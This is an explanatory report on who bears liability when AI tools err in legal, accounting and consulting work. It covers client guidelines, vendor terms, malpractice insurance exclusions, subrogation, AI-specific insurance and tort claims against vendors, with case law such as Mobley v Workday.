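Some clauses appear to limit the scope of a firm's work but actually exclude liability. For example, "We are not responsible for errors in AI output" leaves the firm's task unchanged and excludes liability for doing it badly. An American lawyer could not put this in a standard engagement letter, and a solicitors' firm could not use it to reduce its liability below the SRA's minimum. An accounting firm might try it, but a clearly stated cap on liability for all its work, whatever tools it used, would be more likely to be enforced.

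### What clients demand from firms

Large clients often give their outside lawyers written instructions, known as outside counsel guidelines, and expect firms to accept them to get work. D.C. Bar (2022), a report by the lawyers' association in Washington, covered how these guidelines affect conflicts of interest and future clients' choice of lawyer. The report came well before most firms used generative AI, and it drew comments from law firms and a malpractice insurer.

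Client guidelines can now regulate AI use too. Opinion 512 says that a lawyer must disclose AI use if the client's guidelines require it. Companies seldom publish their guidelines, so the public evidence does not show how many ban AI or require approval. Public buyers disclose more. In March 2024 the UK government gave its purchasing staff sample questions for bidders about whether they use AI to prepare their bids or in the services they offer. For suppliers that produce work with AI, Morgan Lewis lists the use of approved tools and models as a requirement a contract can set.

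If the contract bans AI tools or requires the client to approve them, the client can prove a breach without showing that the firm was careless. A law firm that uses an unapproved tool that invents a judgment has broken its contract, however carefully it worked. The client still has to show that the breach caused its loss. If the work was correct, the client has probably lost nothing, though it could refuse to pay for that work or take its business elsewhere.

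Total bans on AI are difficult to follow because ordinary search, transcription and word-processing software now contains it. A more practical instruction would name the approved tools, prohibit the firm from putting the client's most sensitive documents into them, and require the firm to keep the original output. It would also state that using AI does not reduce the firm's responsibility for its work. A well-advised firm can accept this term because the law usually imposes the same responsibility.

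Some clients may ask the firm to indemnify them for every AI error, even if the firm took reasonable care. The Journal of Accountancy advises accountants not to indemnify clients, because doing so can trigger an exclusion in the firm's malpractice policy. The client may then have to rely on the firm's own money. If an error costs the client £5 million, an insured negligence claim would be worth more than an uninsured indemnity from a ten-person practice with £300,000 in the bank.

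A multinational client can demand approval rights, records and tests, and might agree to a cap on the firm's liability in return for a lower fee. An individual usually cannot dictate such terms, but a woman who hires a divorce lawyer in New York keeps a protection the multinational may have given up, because her lawyer cannot limit liability to her at all. If she hires an accountant, she will probably have to accept the firm's standard cap, and she has no power to inspect its tools. She can ask whether the firm uses AI, who checks the output and how much insurance it has, and choose another firm if the answers are poor.

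### When the client buys the tool

A company can also buy the AI itself, sometimes through its adviser. The accounting and consulting group PwC has sold Harvey's product to clients. Harvey's *Terms of Service (PwC Co-sale)* (July 2025 version) make the buyer a direct customer of Harvey and allow PwC to take a percentage of the fees.

PwC accepts almost no responsibility for the product. The buyer agrees that PwC and its member firms "owe You no duty of care under these Terms or otherwise", as far as the law permits, and make no promises about the usefulness of output. The buyer must bring all claims about the service or its output against Harvey. It must also reimburse PwC, including for legal costs, if somebody else sues PwC over the output. These terms do not affect PwC's engagement letters.

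Responsibility for a wrong answer therefore depends on who used the tool, and for what.

| What happened | Who answers for the error |
|---|---|
| The company's tax team asks Harvey a question and acts on the wrong answer | Harvey, if it broke a promise. Otherwise the company bears the loss. |
| PwC uses Harvey to prepare advice under its own engagement letter | PwC, within the limits of that letter |
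| The company asks PwC to check Harvey's answer, and PwC carelessly misses the error | PwC, if the engagement included the check |
| The company gives Harvey's answer to a lender, which sues PwC | The company, which must reimburse PwC |

In the second and third cases, PwC should not succeed in sending the claim to Harvey by arguing that it concerns output, because the same terms provide that nothing in them modifies PwC's separate engagement. The case is harder when a PwC adviser recommends Harvey as suitable for the company's tax work. If no engagement letter covers that recommendation, the company has only the co-sale terms, which disclaim any duty from PwC to the company. A buyer that relies on PwC's judgment about the product should pay for that advice under an engagement letter, especially since PwC may earn a commission on the sale.

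A claim against Harvey under the co-sale terms faces the same obstacles as one under its main agreement, and the cap is lower for small buyers. The co-sale terms limit Harvey's liability to the amount paid or payable in the previous twelve months, without the $250,000 minimum in the main agreement, which is a later document. Harvey promises to carry at least $2 million of professional liability insurance, but that does not raise the cap. English law governs the contracts of buyers outside the United States, but they would have to arbitrate in San Francisco.

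When the company's own staff use the tool, the company also loses the protection of a professional relationship. If PwC had given the same wrong answer as tax advice, the company could have claimed that PwC failed to take reasonable care. Harvey does not promise that anyone will consider the company's question. The company saves the adviser's fee but has to check the answer itself.

PwC would also have to be careful about selling AI to companies it audits. The SEC staff say that an auditor may compromise its independence by selling audit clients something other than professional services. They allow an auditor to sell its own tax-return software to an audit client if the client's audit committee approves, but not a module that generates tax figures for the financial statements. An AI assistant that can do both would need close examination. The clause requiring the buyer to reimburse PwC is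 also a problem, because an audit client cannot agree to cover the cost of its auditor's negligence.

A client may instead buy a tool and tell its outside law firm to use it. The firm then has no contract with the vendor, so it gets no warranty and probably no right to the vendor's records. It still has to check the output with reasonable care. If the firm doubts the tool, it should say so in writing before starting work. It could also agree with the client that the client will preserve the logs and help the firm get information from the vendor, since only the client has a contract that might require the vendor to provide it.

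## How malpractice insurers have responded

When a client sues over a model error, the firm's malpractice insurer will usually pay, even if the firm can recover nothing from its vendor. Most malpractice policies do not mention AI, so insurers generally treat the error like any other professional mistake. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI, and a firm with such a policy may have to compensate the client itself.

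### How a policy responds to a claim

A policy must first cover the kind of work that went wrong. American policies typically insure liability for "professional services", which they define by profession. The SRA's minimum terms for solicitors' firms cover civil liability arising from private legal practice. Neither definition depends on the tools the professional used.

The firm pays the first part of a claim, called the deductible in the US and the excess in the UK, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy's limit. In many American policies, the cost of defending the claim also counts towards the limit. Suppose an accounting practice with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible loses a $1.2 million claim that costs $150,000 to defend. The practice pays $350,000 in all if defence costs count towards the limit, or $200,000 if the insurer pays them on top.

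Malpractice cover is normally "claims-made". As Marsh's *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form* (2026) explains, a claim falls under the policy in force when the firm notifies the insurer, not the one in force when the firm made the mistake. If an accountant's tool applies the wrong tax rate in 2026, the insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2028, and the client claims in 2030, the exclusion applies.

Under the SRA's terms, a policy also covers later claims that arise from circumstances the firm first reported to its insurer while the policy was in force. A firm whose insurer proposes an AI exclusion at renewal should therefore look for AI errors that may lead to claims and report them before the old policy ends. It cannot report errors that nobody has discovered, so the exclusion can also remove cover for past mistakes.

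### Where AI use could defeat cover

Even if a policy has no AI exclusion, the insurer may argue that unchecked AI output is not a professional service. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) warns policyholders to expect this argument. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, the insurance broker Sean Burke gives the example of a brief that cites six fictitious cases without adequate verification. He thinks an insurer might argue that the lawyer was acting outside the practice of law.

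The argument is weak in that example because filing a brief for a client is a legal service, and malpractice insurance is meant to cover services that professionals perform carelessly. An insurer would have a stronger argument if no professional took part, for instance if a chatbot on a firm's website advised a stranger about a tenancy.

Disputes about what the firm knew, and when it told the insurer, are more common. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Notable Professional Liability Insurance Decisions of 2025 Report* covers both late notice and prior knowledge. AI puts more at stake in these disputes because one discovery can reveal dozens of errors. Suppose a partner in an American practice learns in November that an AI tool used the wrong rate in 30 tax returns, and tells nobody. The practice changes insurer in January, and a client sues in March. The old insurer can refuse to pay because the practice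 reported nothing while its policy was in force, and the new insurer can refuse because the partner already knew about the errors.

A wrong answer on the application form can also reduce cover. British firms must give insurers a fair presentation of the risk, which means disclosing whatever would influence a prudent insurer. If a firm carelessly fails to do so and the insurer would have charged more, the Insurance Act 2015 lets the insurer reduce what it pays:

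payment = insured loss × (premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged)

Suppose a consultancy tells its insurer that staff review all AI output when they do not. It pays a premium of £80,000, and the insurer can show that it would have charged £100,000 had it known. On an insured loss of £1 million, the insurer owes £800,000. If the insurer would have refused to cover the consultancy at all, it can cancel the policy from the start, return the premium and pay nothing. As with an engagement letter, a firm should describe only the checks it actually makes.

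Insurance often doesn't cover some costs of an error, whether or not an AI model caused it. The SRA's terms let insurers exclude fines, as well as liability that a firm accepts under a contract for goods or services supplied to it. In *Impact Funding Solutions v AIG Europe* (2016), the UK Supreme Court applied an exclusion of the second kind to a law firm's liability under a litigation funding agreement. A solicitors' firm that has agreed to indemnify OpenAI for claims about output should therefore assume it would have to pay any indemnity itself.

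### What insurers of American lawyers report

The best available evidence on claims comes from the insurance broker EPIC, which published its 16th annual survey of lawyers' malpractice claims in 2026. Eileen Garczynski surveyed senior claims executives at 13 insurers, which together insure more than 80% of the Am Law 200, a list of the highest-earning American law firms. Seven of the 13 had seen an increase in AI-related claims over the previous year.

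*More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the question concerned actual malpractice claims. In earlier years, insurers had treated AI mainly as a future risk. The change therefore seems real, but EPIC's announcement does not give the number of AI-related claims or their cost. An insurer whose claims rose from zero to one would be counted as seeing an increase, just like an insurer whose claims rose from 10 to 50.

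Wider use of AI could also explain the increase, even if AI does not make lawyers more careless. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, cites a separate report in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI for work rose from 31% to 69% in a year. If each user were as likely to cause a claim as before, that growth alone would more than double the number of claims involving AI.

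Other causes of loss remain much larger. Conflicts of interest were the first or second most common error for 46% of the insurers, and 77% placed trusts and estates among the three practice areas with the most claims. Nine of the 13 had set aside money for at least one claim of more than $100 million in the previous two years. Sullivan reports that only one of the 15 claims of that size appears to have involved litigation. An insurer has more to fear from an AI error in the documents for a large business sale than from invented citations in court filings, which attract the most publicity.

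The survey covers large American firms and provides little information about sole practitioners, accountants or doctors. EPIC also sells malpractice insurance, so it benefits when firms worry about their cover. In England, Howden's *1 April 2026 solicitors’ PII renewal review* (2026) found no significant AI-related claims, and a Howden executive repeated this later in the year. Frank Maher, a lawyer who advises firms on professional indemnity insurance, had seen only limited exposure, mainly the risk of costs orders over invented citations.

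The American market has stayed relatively stable despite the new claims. Garczynski told Snape this was because insurers were willing to sell more cover than firms needed. Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends* similarly describes largely flat prices per lawyer. Most of the 13 insurers in EPIC's survey planned to raise rates in 2026, but EPIC links this to the cost of defending claims, which 11 of the 13 said had risen materially.

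### Silent policies, express cover and sublimits

A policy that does not mention AI is called "silent". The insurer has to pay for a model error if the claim meets the policy's ordinary terms. Burke reports that underwriters expect to cover AI-related claims when firms use AI appropriately. Although this expectation is not a term of the policy, it should worry firms because the claims they most need to insure come from inappropriate use. Unless the policy itself requires certain checks, however, an insurer cannot easily refuse a negligence claim on the ground that the firm was negligent.

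A policy that expressly covers work done with AI removes some of this doubt. It might define professional services to include "services that the insured performs with the help of artificial intelligence". A firm should check that this wording adds to its existing cover rather than replacing it with something narrower, such as cover only for tools the insurer has approved.

Some insurers have started to cover AI expressly but with a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of claim, according to the trade publication Insurance Insider US. This can leave a firm worse off than a "silent" policy, which doesn't mention AI. If a firm has a $5 million policy with a $250,000 sublimit for AI, the insurer pays only $250,000 towards a $2 million claim over a model error. Under a silent policy with the same $5 million limit, it would probably have paid the whole claim, less the deductible.

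### The Berkley and Hamilton exclusions

The American insurer Berkley has written the broadest public AI exclusion. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the text. Berkley intended it for directors' and officers' liability, fiduciary liability, and errors and omissions policies, the American category that includes malpractice cover. It excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI "by any person or entity". It also excludes claims over a firm's failure to detect AI-generated content from others, train staff or adopt an AI policy.

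Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition covers many spam filters and fraud detectors as well as chatbots.

Hamilton, another insurer, introduced AI exclusions as early as 2024. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, Hamilton has an exclusion for claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to prompts. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from an actual policy that links claims to AI in the same words but applies only to use "by the 'insured'". The table compares that clause with Berkley's.

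| What happened | Berkley's exclusion | The generative AI exclusion quoted by Haynes Boone |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer relies on a case that a chatbot invented | No cover | No cover |
| An accountant's software misclassifies expenses, using machine learning but not generative AI | Probably no cover | Covered |
| A lawyer fails to notice that the other side's document is an AI forgery | No cover | Covered, because the lawyer did not use AI |
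| A consultant gives bad advice that she wrote herself, after AI correctly summarised the client's files | Probably covered, because AI did not cause the error | Open to dispute, because the work "involved" AI |
| A client wrongly alleges that the firm used AI | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |

The situation in the last row arises because both exclusions apply to "actual or alleged" use. A client who blames AI in a lawsuit may therefore put at risk the insurance that would pay the compensation, so clients' lawyers have a reason to describe the mistake simply as bad advice.

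Lawyers for policyholders argue that courts should read these clauses narrowly. Policyholder Pulse points out that American courts interpret exclusions against the insurer, and that an insurer generally has to defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. If a client alleges both an invented citation and a missed deadline, the insurer could therefore have to defend the firm against both allegations. But Crawford notes that courts often read "arising out of" to require only a causal connection. In his example, an AI exclusion might apply to a costly typo in a reply that an email program suggested, even though a person failed to proofread it.

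Policyholder Pulse also argues that an exclusion isn't allowed to "swallow" the cover the firm bought. This argument isn't yet very strong for most professional firms, because they still do plenty of work without AI. It will get stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary office software, because an exclusion for all work done with that software would leave little to insure. Policyholder Pulse further suggests claiming under policies that predate the exclusions. This suits general liability insurance, where the date of the injury usually decides which policy applies, but it seldom helps with claims-made malpractice cover.

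*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, July 2026) reported that no leading court decision had yet interpreted an AI exclusion. Until one does, firms have reason to try to negotiate the wording. Replacing an exclusion's "in any way involving" with "caused solely by" would restore cover for most errors that a professional should have caught, because the professional's own carelessness would also be a cause.

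### The January 2026 exclusions for general liability policies

Reports about AI exclusions often concern general liability insurance rather than malpractice insurance. General liability policies cover a business for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for these policies from 1 January 2026.

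| Form | What it excludes if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

If a consultancy published an AI-written article that libelled a competitor, CG 40 48 could remove the consultancy's cover for the claim. None of the three forms changes a malpractice policy. A patient harmed by a wrong dose has suffered bodily injury, but general liability policies for medical practices usually exclude claims over medical care anyway.

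Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms. He told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurers have increasingly filed for permission from state regulators to use the forms, but a filing shows only that an insurer wants the option.

### How common AI exclusions are in malpractice policies

Sources appear to disagree about how common AI exclusions are, partly because they describe different things. Burke says that the vast majority of law firms' malpractice policies have no express AI exclusion. In May 2026, Insurance Insider US reported, based on interviews with brokers, that most policies across the professions did not mention AI and that exclusions were not widespread. Some brokers, though, had seen sweeping exclusions in policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities.

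Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* gives a more alarming account, in which many insurers are adopting absolute exclusions, particularly in management and professional liability policies. But its examples are directors' and officers', employment practices and fiduciary cover, not malpractice insurance. Fenwick, another law firm, finds that insurers who expressly address AI exclude it more often than they cover it. This is consistent with the brokers' account, because most insurers may not have addressed AI at all.

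Brokers' evidence is the most direct, since they see the policies that firms buy. It suggests that exclusions still affect only a minority of malpractice policies. Nobody has published a count, so the size of that minority is unknown.

Competition helps explain why more insurers have not added AI exclusions. A broker told Insurance Insider US that insurers do not want to damage long relationships by imposing a broad exclusion before they understand the risk. A law firm that uses AI every day would also have good reason to switch insurers if its current one excluded AI. Insurers may become less cautious about adding exclusions if underwriting capacity shrinks or they face a few large claims. Alana McMullin, a Lathrop GPM partner who defends clients in insurance disputes, expects some form of AI exclusion to spread rapidly to most kinds of policy, though she also thinks some insurers will prefer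 to charge extra for the risk.

### What insurers ask, and whether the answers matter

Marsh's 2026 form for English solicitors is more than 18 pages long and contains one question about AI: "Do you have a policy regarding AI and in particular Generative AI?" The firm ticks yes or no and adds brief details. Howden reports that other insurers ask how each practice area uses AI, what governance the firm has and whether staff receive training. One firm owner told the Law Gazette they were astonished by the number of AI questions on the renewal form.

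In the United States, Burke describes the inquiry as largely box-ticking, while Garczynski says that many insurers ask supplementary questions and want evidence that firms are managing the risk. Insurance Insider US reports that insurers of financial companies are asking whether AI output stays inside the business or reaches customers. The question is useful for professional firms too, because they can catch an error in an internal memo before it reaches a client.

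The published questions are about the firm's own conduct. Marsh's form has no question about which AI vendor the firm uses or what liability cap it accepted, although both affect what the insurer could recover after paying a claim.

There is little evidence that the answers change what firms pay. Burke predicts that within 12 to 18 months firms without documented AI procedures will no longer get the best terms. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, discuss a report's forecast that prices will reflect the quality of a firm's AI governance. Shahid reports in the Law Society Gazette that, according to figures from the broker Lockton, the cost of English solicitors' primary cover fell by an average of 11% as a share of fee income in 2025/26. Insurers competed hard for business while AI use was growing, so any extra charge for AI was too small to stop prices falling.

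An average could still hide differences between careful and careless firms. To find them, an insurer would have to compare the premiums of firms with similar work, size and claims history but different answers to questions about AI. It would also need claims data to show whether the answers predict losses.

These sources also do not show that the questions have made firms check output more carefully. A modest discount probably would not make them do so. If a firm with 100 lawyers pays a £200,000 premium, a 5% discount saves it £10,000. At £100 an hour, that buys one extra hour of checking per lawyer per year. An insurer could have more influence by refusing to cover firms that let AI agents act without approval, or by requiring firms to record who checked each piece of advice. But when the market has spare capacity, a firm that dislikes such a condition can usually switch to another insurer.

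### Compulsory cover in England and Wales

Solicitors' firms in England and Wales have much better protection against AI exclusions than American firms. The SRA requires them to buy insurance that meets its minimum terms, which list the only exclusions allowed. AI isn't on the list, so an insurer cannot add Berkley's clause to a firm's compulsory cover.

The closest permitted exclusion concerns cyber risks and includes the "partial or total failure of any computer system". It preserves cover for the firm's civil liability to clients, even if an insurer argues that a hallucination is a partial failure. New Law Journal's *Affirmative cyber cover* (2021), written when the SRA proposed the clause, explains that the clause protects clients and third parties but generally doesn't cover the firm's own losses. If an AI tool corrupts a firm's files, the firm may have to pay to restore them, while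 its insurer still compensates a client who received bad advice.

The minimum terms also stop insurers from refusing cover on most other grounds. An insurer cannot cancel the policy or reduce a payment because the firm gave a false answer about AI, even a fraudulent one. It pays the client and may then seek reimbursement from whoever was responsible, to the extent just and equitable. The excess does not apply to defence costs, which the policy must cover without a monetary limit. If the firm fails to pay the client the excess within 30 days, the client can require the insurer to pay it.

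These rules protect clients well, but they leave three gaps for firms.

1. Cover above the compulsory £2 million or £3 million need not follow the minimum terms, as Howden points out. If a company with £3 million of compulsory cover owes a client £5 million for an AI error, and its additional policy excludes AI, it has to find the other £2 million itself.
2. An insurer may be able to treat many claims as one, so that a single limit applies to all of them.
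3. An insurer that dislikes a firm's use of AI can charge more or refuse to renew. A firm that cannot find compulsory cover eventually has to stop practising.

Aggregation, the treatment of several claims as one, matters for AI because a single flaw can affect many clients. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect insurers to strengthen aggregation clauses for this reason. The effect of aggregation depends on the size of the claims. The table illustrates this with 40 clients, a £3 million limit and a £50,000 excess.

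| Loss per client | Who pays if there are 40 claims | Who pays if there is one claim |
|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | Firm £2 million, insurer £400,000 | Firm £50,000, insurer £2.35 million |
| £200,000 | Firm £2 million, insurer £6 million | Firm £5 million, insurer £3 million |

Aggregation helps a firm with many small claims but hurts one with many large claims. The minimum terms let an insurer combine claims that arise from one act or omission, or from similar acts "in a series of related matters or transactions". In *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the transactions must be connected to each other. Claims from forty unrelated clients whose leases went through the same faulty tool probably do not meet that test. An insurer could argue that the firm's decision to install the tool was a single act that caused all the losses. The firm would reply that it made a separate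 mistake each time it failed to check a lease.

Maher expects insurers eventually to seek AI exclusions, as they did for cyber risks. They would have to persuade the SRA to change its rules. The 2021 cyber clause also needed approval from the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators. Under the SRA's *Participating Insurers Agreement 2025/26*, a change would apply to existing policies at renewal or within 18 months. The cyber precedent suggests regulators might let insurers exclude some of a firm's own losses from AI but keep the cover for clients.

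Lockton's *The advantages of solicitors’ minimum terms and conditions* describes other professions' compulsory cover as lower in standard than solicitors'. Management consultants generally have no compulsory terms, and most American states do not require lawyers to buy malpractice insurance. NHS trusts in England rely on a state indemnity scheme for clinical negligence, so an exclusion in a commercial policy would not affect their patients' claims.

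### Subrogation: pursuing the vendor after paying

Subrogation lets an insurer that has paid a firm's client bring the firm's claim against the vendor, often in the firm's name. The insurer has to prove that the vendor breached the contract, overcome the exclusion of indirect losses, accept the liability cap and usually go to arbitration.

The cap also affects how the firm and its insurer share any recovery. In *Lord Napier and Ettrick v Hunter* (1993), the House of Lords held that money recovered goes first to losses above the policy's limit, then to the insurer, and last to the excess. If a solicitors' firm with a £3 million limit and a £50,000 excess recovers £200,000 from its AI vendor, none of that money goes towards the excess until the insurer has been repaid in full.

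| Paid to the client | Firm's share of the payment | Insurer's share of the payment | Who receives the £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £50,000 | £950,000 | The insurer |
| £4 million | £1 million | £3 million | The firm |

Many American states let the policyholder recover its whole loss before the insurer takes a share, though the policy can often change this. If the loss is well above the limit, an insurer could therefore win the claim against the vendor and receive nothing.

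Even when the insurer would keep the money, suing the vendor may not be worthwhile. If the cap is $250,000 and the insurer has a 30% chance of recovering it, the claim is worth $75,000 before costs. Arbitration with expert evidence about an AI system could easily cost more. Insurance Insider US, citing Testudo, a company that arranges AI liability insurance, reports that lawsuits over law firms' reliance on AI do not name the vendors as defendants. Testudo attributes this to contracts that transfer liability to the firm using the tool.

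Unlike an individual firm, an insurer with hundreds of policyholders may notice that several have reported the same fault in the same product. If 20 firms had claims worth $75,000 each, the total would be $1.5 million, enough to justify hiring an expert whose work could support them all. The insurer could also help firms meet OpenAI's conditions for grouping arbitrations by referring enough of them to the same lawyers.

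A firm can unintentionally damage its insurer's right to recover money from an AI vendor. After an error, the vendor might offer three months' free service if the firm gives up all further claims. Accepting may leave the insurer with no claim against the vendor, and an American insurer could then refuse to pay the client's claim. An English solicitors' insurer would still have to pay the client but might seek reimbursement from those responsible. A firm should get its insurer's consent before accepting such an offer.

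An insurer should expect a firm to have bought software on standard terms, including a cap on the vendor's liability agreed before anything went wrong. Some commercial contracts go further and waive subrogation, the insurer's right to recover what it paid on a claim from the party responsible for the loss, so a firm should check that its policy allows such a waiver before signing.

### Insurance for AI performance

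Insurers have also begun to sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for AI performance since 2018. Armilla, a start-up that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched an AI liability product in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, is also in this market.

These products can have two different triggers. A performance policy pays when a system falls below an agreed measure, such as 95% accuracy on a set test, while a liability policy pays when somebody has a legal claim over what the system did. Munich Re's cover began with performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. Armilla's can pay when a tool becomes less accurate than when Armilla assessed it. AIUC's covers harm that agents cause, for example through hallucinations or unauthorised actions.

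A performance policy may not cover the loss that matters most to a professional firm. If a tool scores 96% against a threshold of 95%, the policy pays nothing, even if one of the remaining errors costs a client £1 million. If the score falls to 88%, the insurer pays the vendor, which passes money on to firms only if it has promised to.

This insurance may therefore be most useful for supporting a better warranty. A vendor could promise to pay each of 1,000 firms £10,000 if its product failed an agreed accuracy test, so a failure would cost it £10 million. If the chance of failure were 3% a year, the expected annual cost would be £300,000, or £300 per firm, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer would also want to see the test results, and might charge less for a product that passed comfortably. The prospect of a lower premium would give the vendor a financial reason to improve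 accuracy, which its liability caps do little to provide.

Vendors' liability insurance is less helpful to firms under current contracts, because an insurer pays only what the vendor legally owes, and the vendor's terms usually limit that to a year's fees or nothing. A firm that learns its vendor has $10 million of AI cover should ask for a liability cap closer to that amount.

A professional firm might also buy its own AI policy to replace cover that its malpractice policy excludes. It needs to compare how the two policies define AI. If the malpractice policy excludes every system that infers outputs from inputs, and the AI policy covers only three named chatbots, neither might cover an error by the firm's tax software. The AI policy should also cover clients' negligence claims, defence costs and work the firm did before the policy began.

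Buyers have little public information about the coverage limits that firms and vendors obtain or the claims these insurers have paid. National Law Review expects dedicated AI cover to become normal if more insurers follow Berkley. For now, a firm whose malpractice policy does not mention AI is probably better protected by that policy than by a new product with an untested trigger.

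## When clients can claim against the vendor directly

A client may be unable to recover its whole loss from the firm that advised it, perhaps because the firm has too little insurance or its engagement letter caps what it owes. The vendor has more money, but the client normally has no contract with it.

### What the vendor's contract cannot block

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement states that nothing in it gives an outsider any right to sue, "contractual or otherwise". A law firm's client therefore cannot enforce OpenAI's warranty or claim under its indemnity. The client can still sue under tort law, which covers negligence and defective products, because a tort claim does not depend on the agreement. The House of Lords established this in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), when it allowed a woman to sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her.

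The vendor's liability cap does not bind the client either, so a vendor that owes a firm at most $20,000 could in principle owe the firm's client $1 million. But two obstacles stop most clients from holding the vendor liable.

*A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) explains that a claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it and so caused harm that led to a loss. Courts readily find a duty not to injure people, but they usually find no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, because such losses can spread almost without limit. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. Most errors in law, accounting and consulting cause only financial loss, while a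 medical error may injure someone.

A vendor will argue that the loss resulted from the professional's failure to check the output. This argument is strong if the professional knew the output was wrong and used it anyway. It is weaker if the professional skipped a check, because vendors expect some users to miss errors, which is why they warn about them. It fails if a careful professional could not have found the error. American drug makers have a related defence, the learned intermediary rule, under which a maker that adequately warns the doctor need not warn the patient. The vendor of a hospital tool would probably try to rely on the same rule.

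Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A vendor can still argue that the professional was at fault.

### Negligent misstatement

The law makes an exception to the rule on financial loss for some false statements. In England, the client would have to prove that the vendor took responsibility to the client for the statement, made it carelessly, and could foresee that the client would reasonably rely on it. The vendor must usually know who will receive the statement, or at least that they belong to an identifiable group, and what they will use it for.

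*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990) is the most helpful precedent for clients. A surveyor valued a house for a mortgage lender and missed a serious defect. The House of Lords held the surveyor liable to the buyer, who had no contract with him, and refused to enforce his disclaimer because it was unreasonable. But the surveyor knew that this particular buyer would probably rely on his report to buy the house, whereas an AI vendor knows only that its customers have clients.

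The UK Supreme Court applied this knowledge requirement strictly in *Playboy Club London v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro* (2018). A casino had an associated company ask a bank whether a gambler was creditworthy, and the bank carelessly gave a good reference. The casino lost money but could not recover it from the bank, because the bank did not know the reference was for the casino. A client whose name the vendor has never seen is in a worse position than the casino was.

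American courts often follow a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Under this rule, people who carelessly supply false information to guide others in business can be liable to a limited group to whom they know the recipient will pass it. A client could argue that a legal AI vendor knows its product's answers will reach law firms' clients. The vendor would reply that clients receive and rely on the lawyer's advice, not the AI's output, and that its warnings made it unreasonable to rely on unchecked output.

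The client's argument would be stronger if the firm let clients question the tool themselves through a website, because no professional would review the answers before clients saw them. The vendor could still point to its warnings.

### Product liability

American product liability law generally requires the claimant to prove that a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the harm. Software does not always count as a product. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book are not a product.

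In the leading recent AI case, *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

A patient could use the same distinction by complaining that the software had no check for missing allergies, which is about design, rather than that one summary was wrong, which is about information. American product liability law usually does not cover clients who lost only money.

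Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not cover them either, and it does not clearly treat software supplied on its own as a product. An NHS patient has less need to claim against the vendor, because the trust is responsible for the standard of care no matter who supplied the software.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, one less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

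American discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software performs that function. She asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges. If the vendor were not liable as an agent, she reasoned, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers would not know about the design.

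Lin ruled at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true. She therefore did not decide whether Workday discriminated or was in fact an agent. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally, but allowed the claim that its tools had worse effects on protected groups to proceed.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the California law claims survived because Workday is headquartered in the state. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age group and refuse to let the other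 claims proceed as class actions. It argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) describes the case as "far from a final merits decision".

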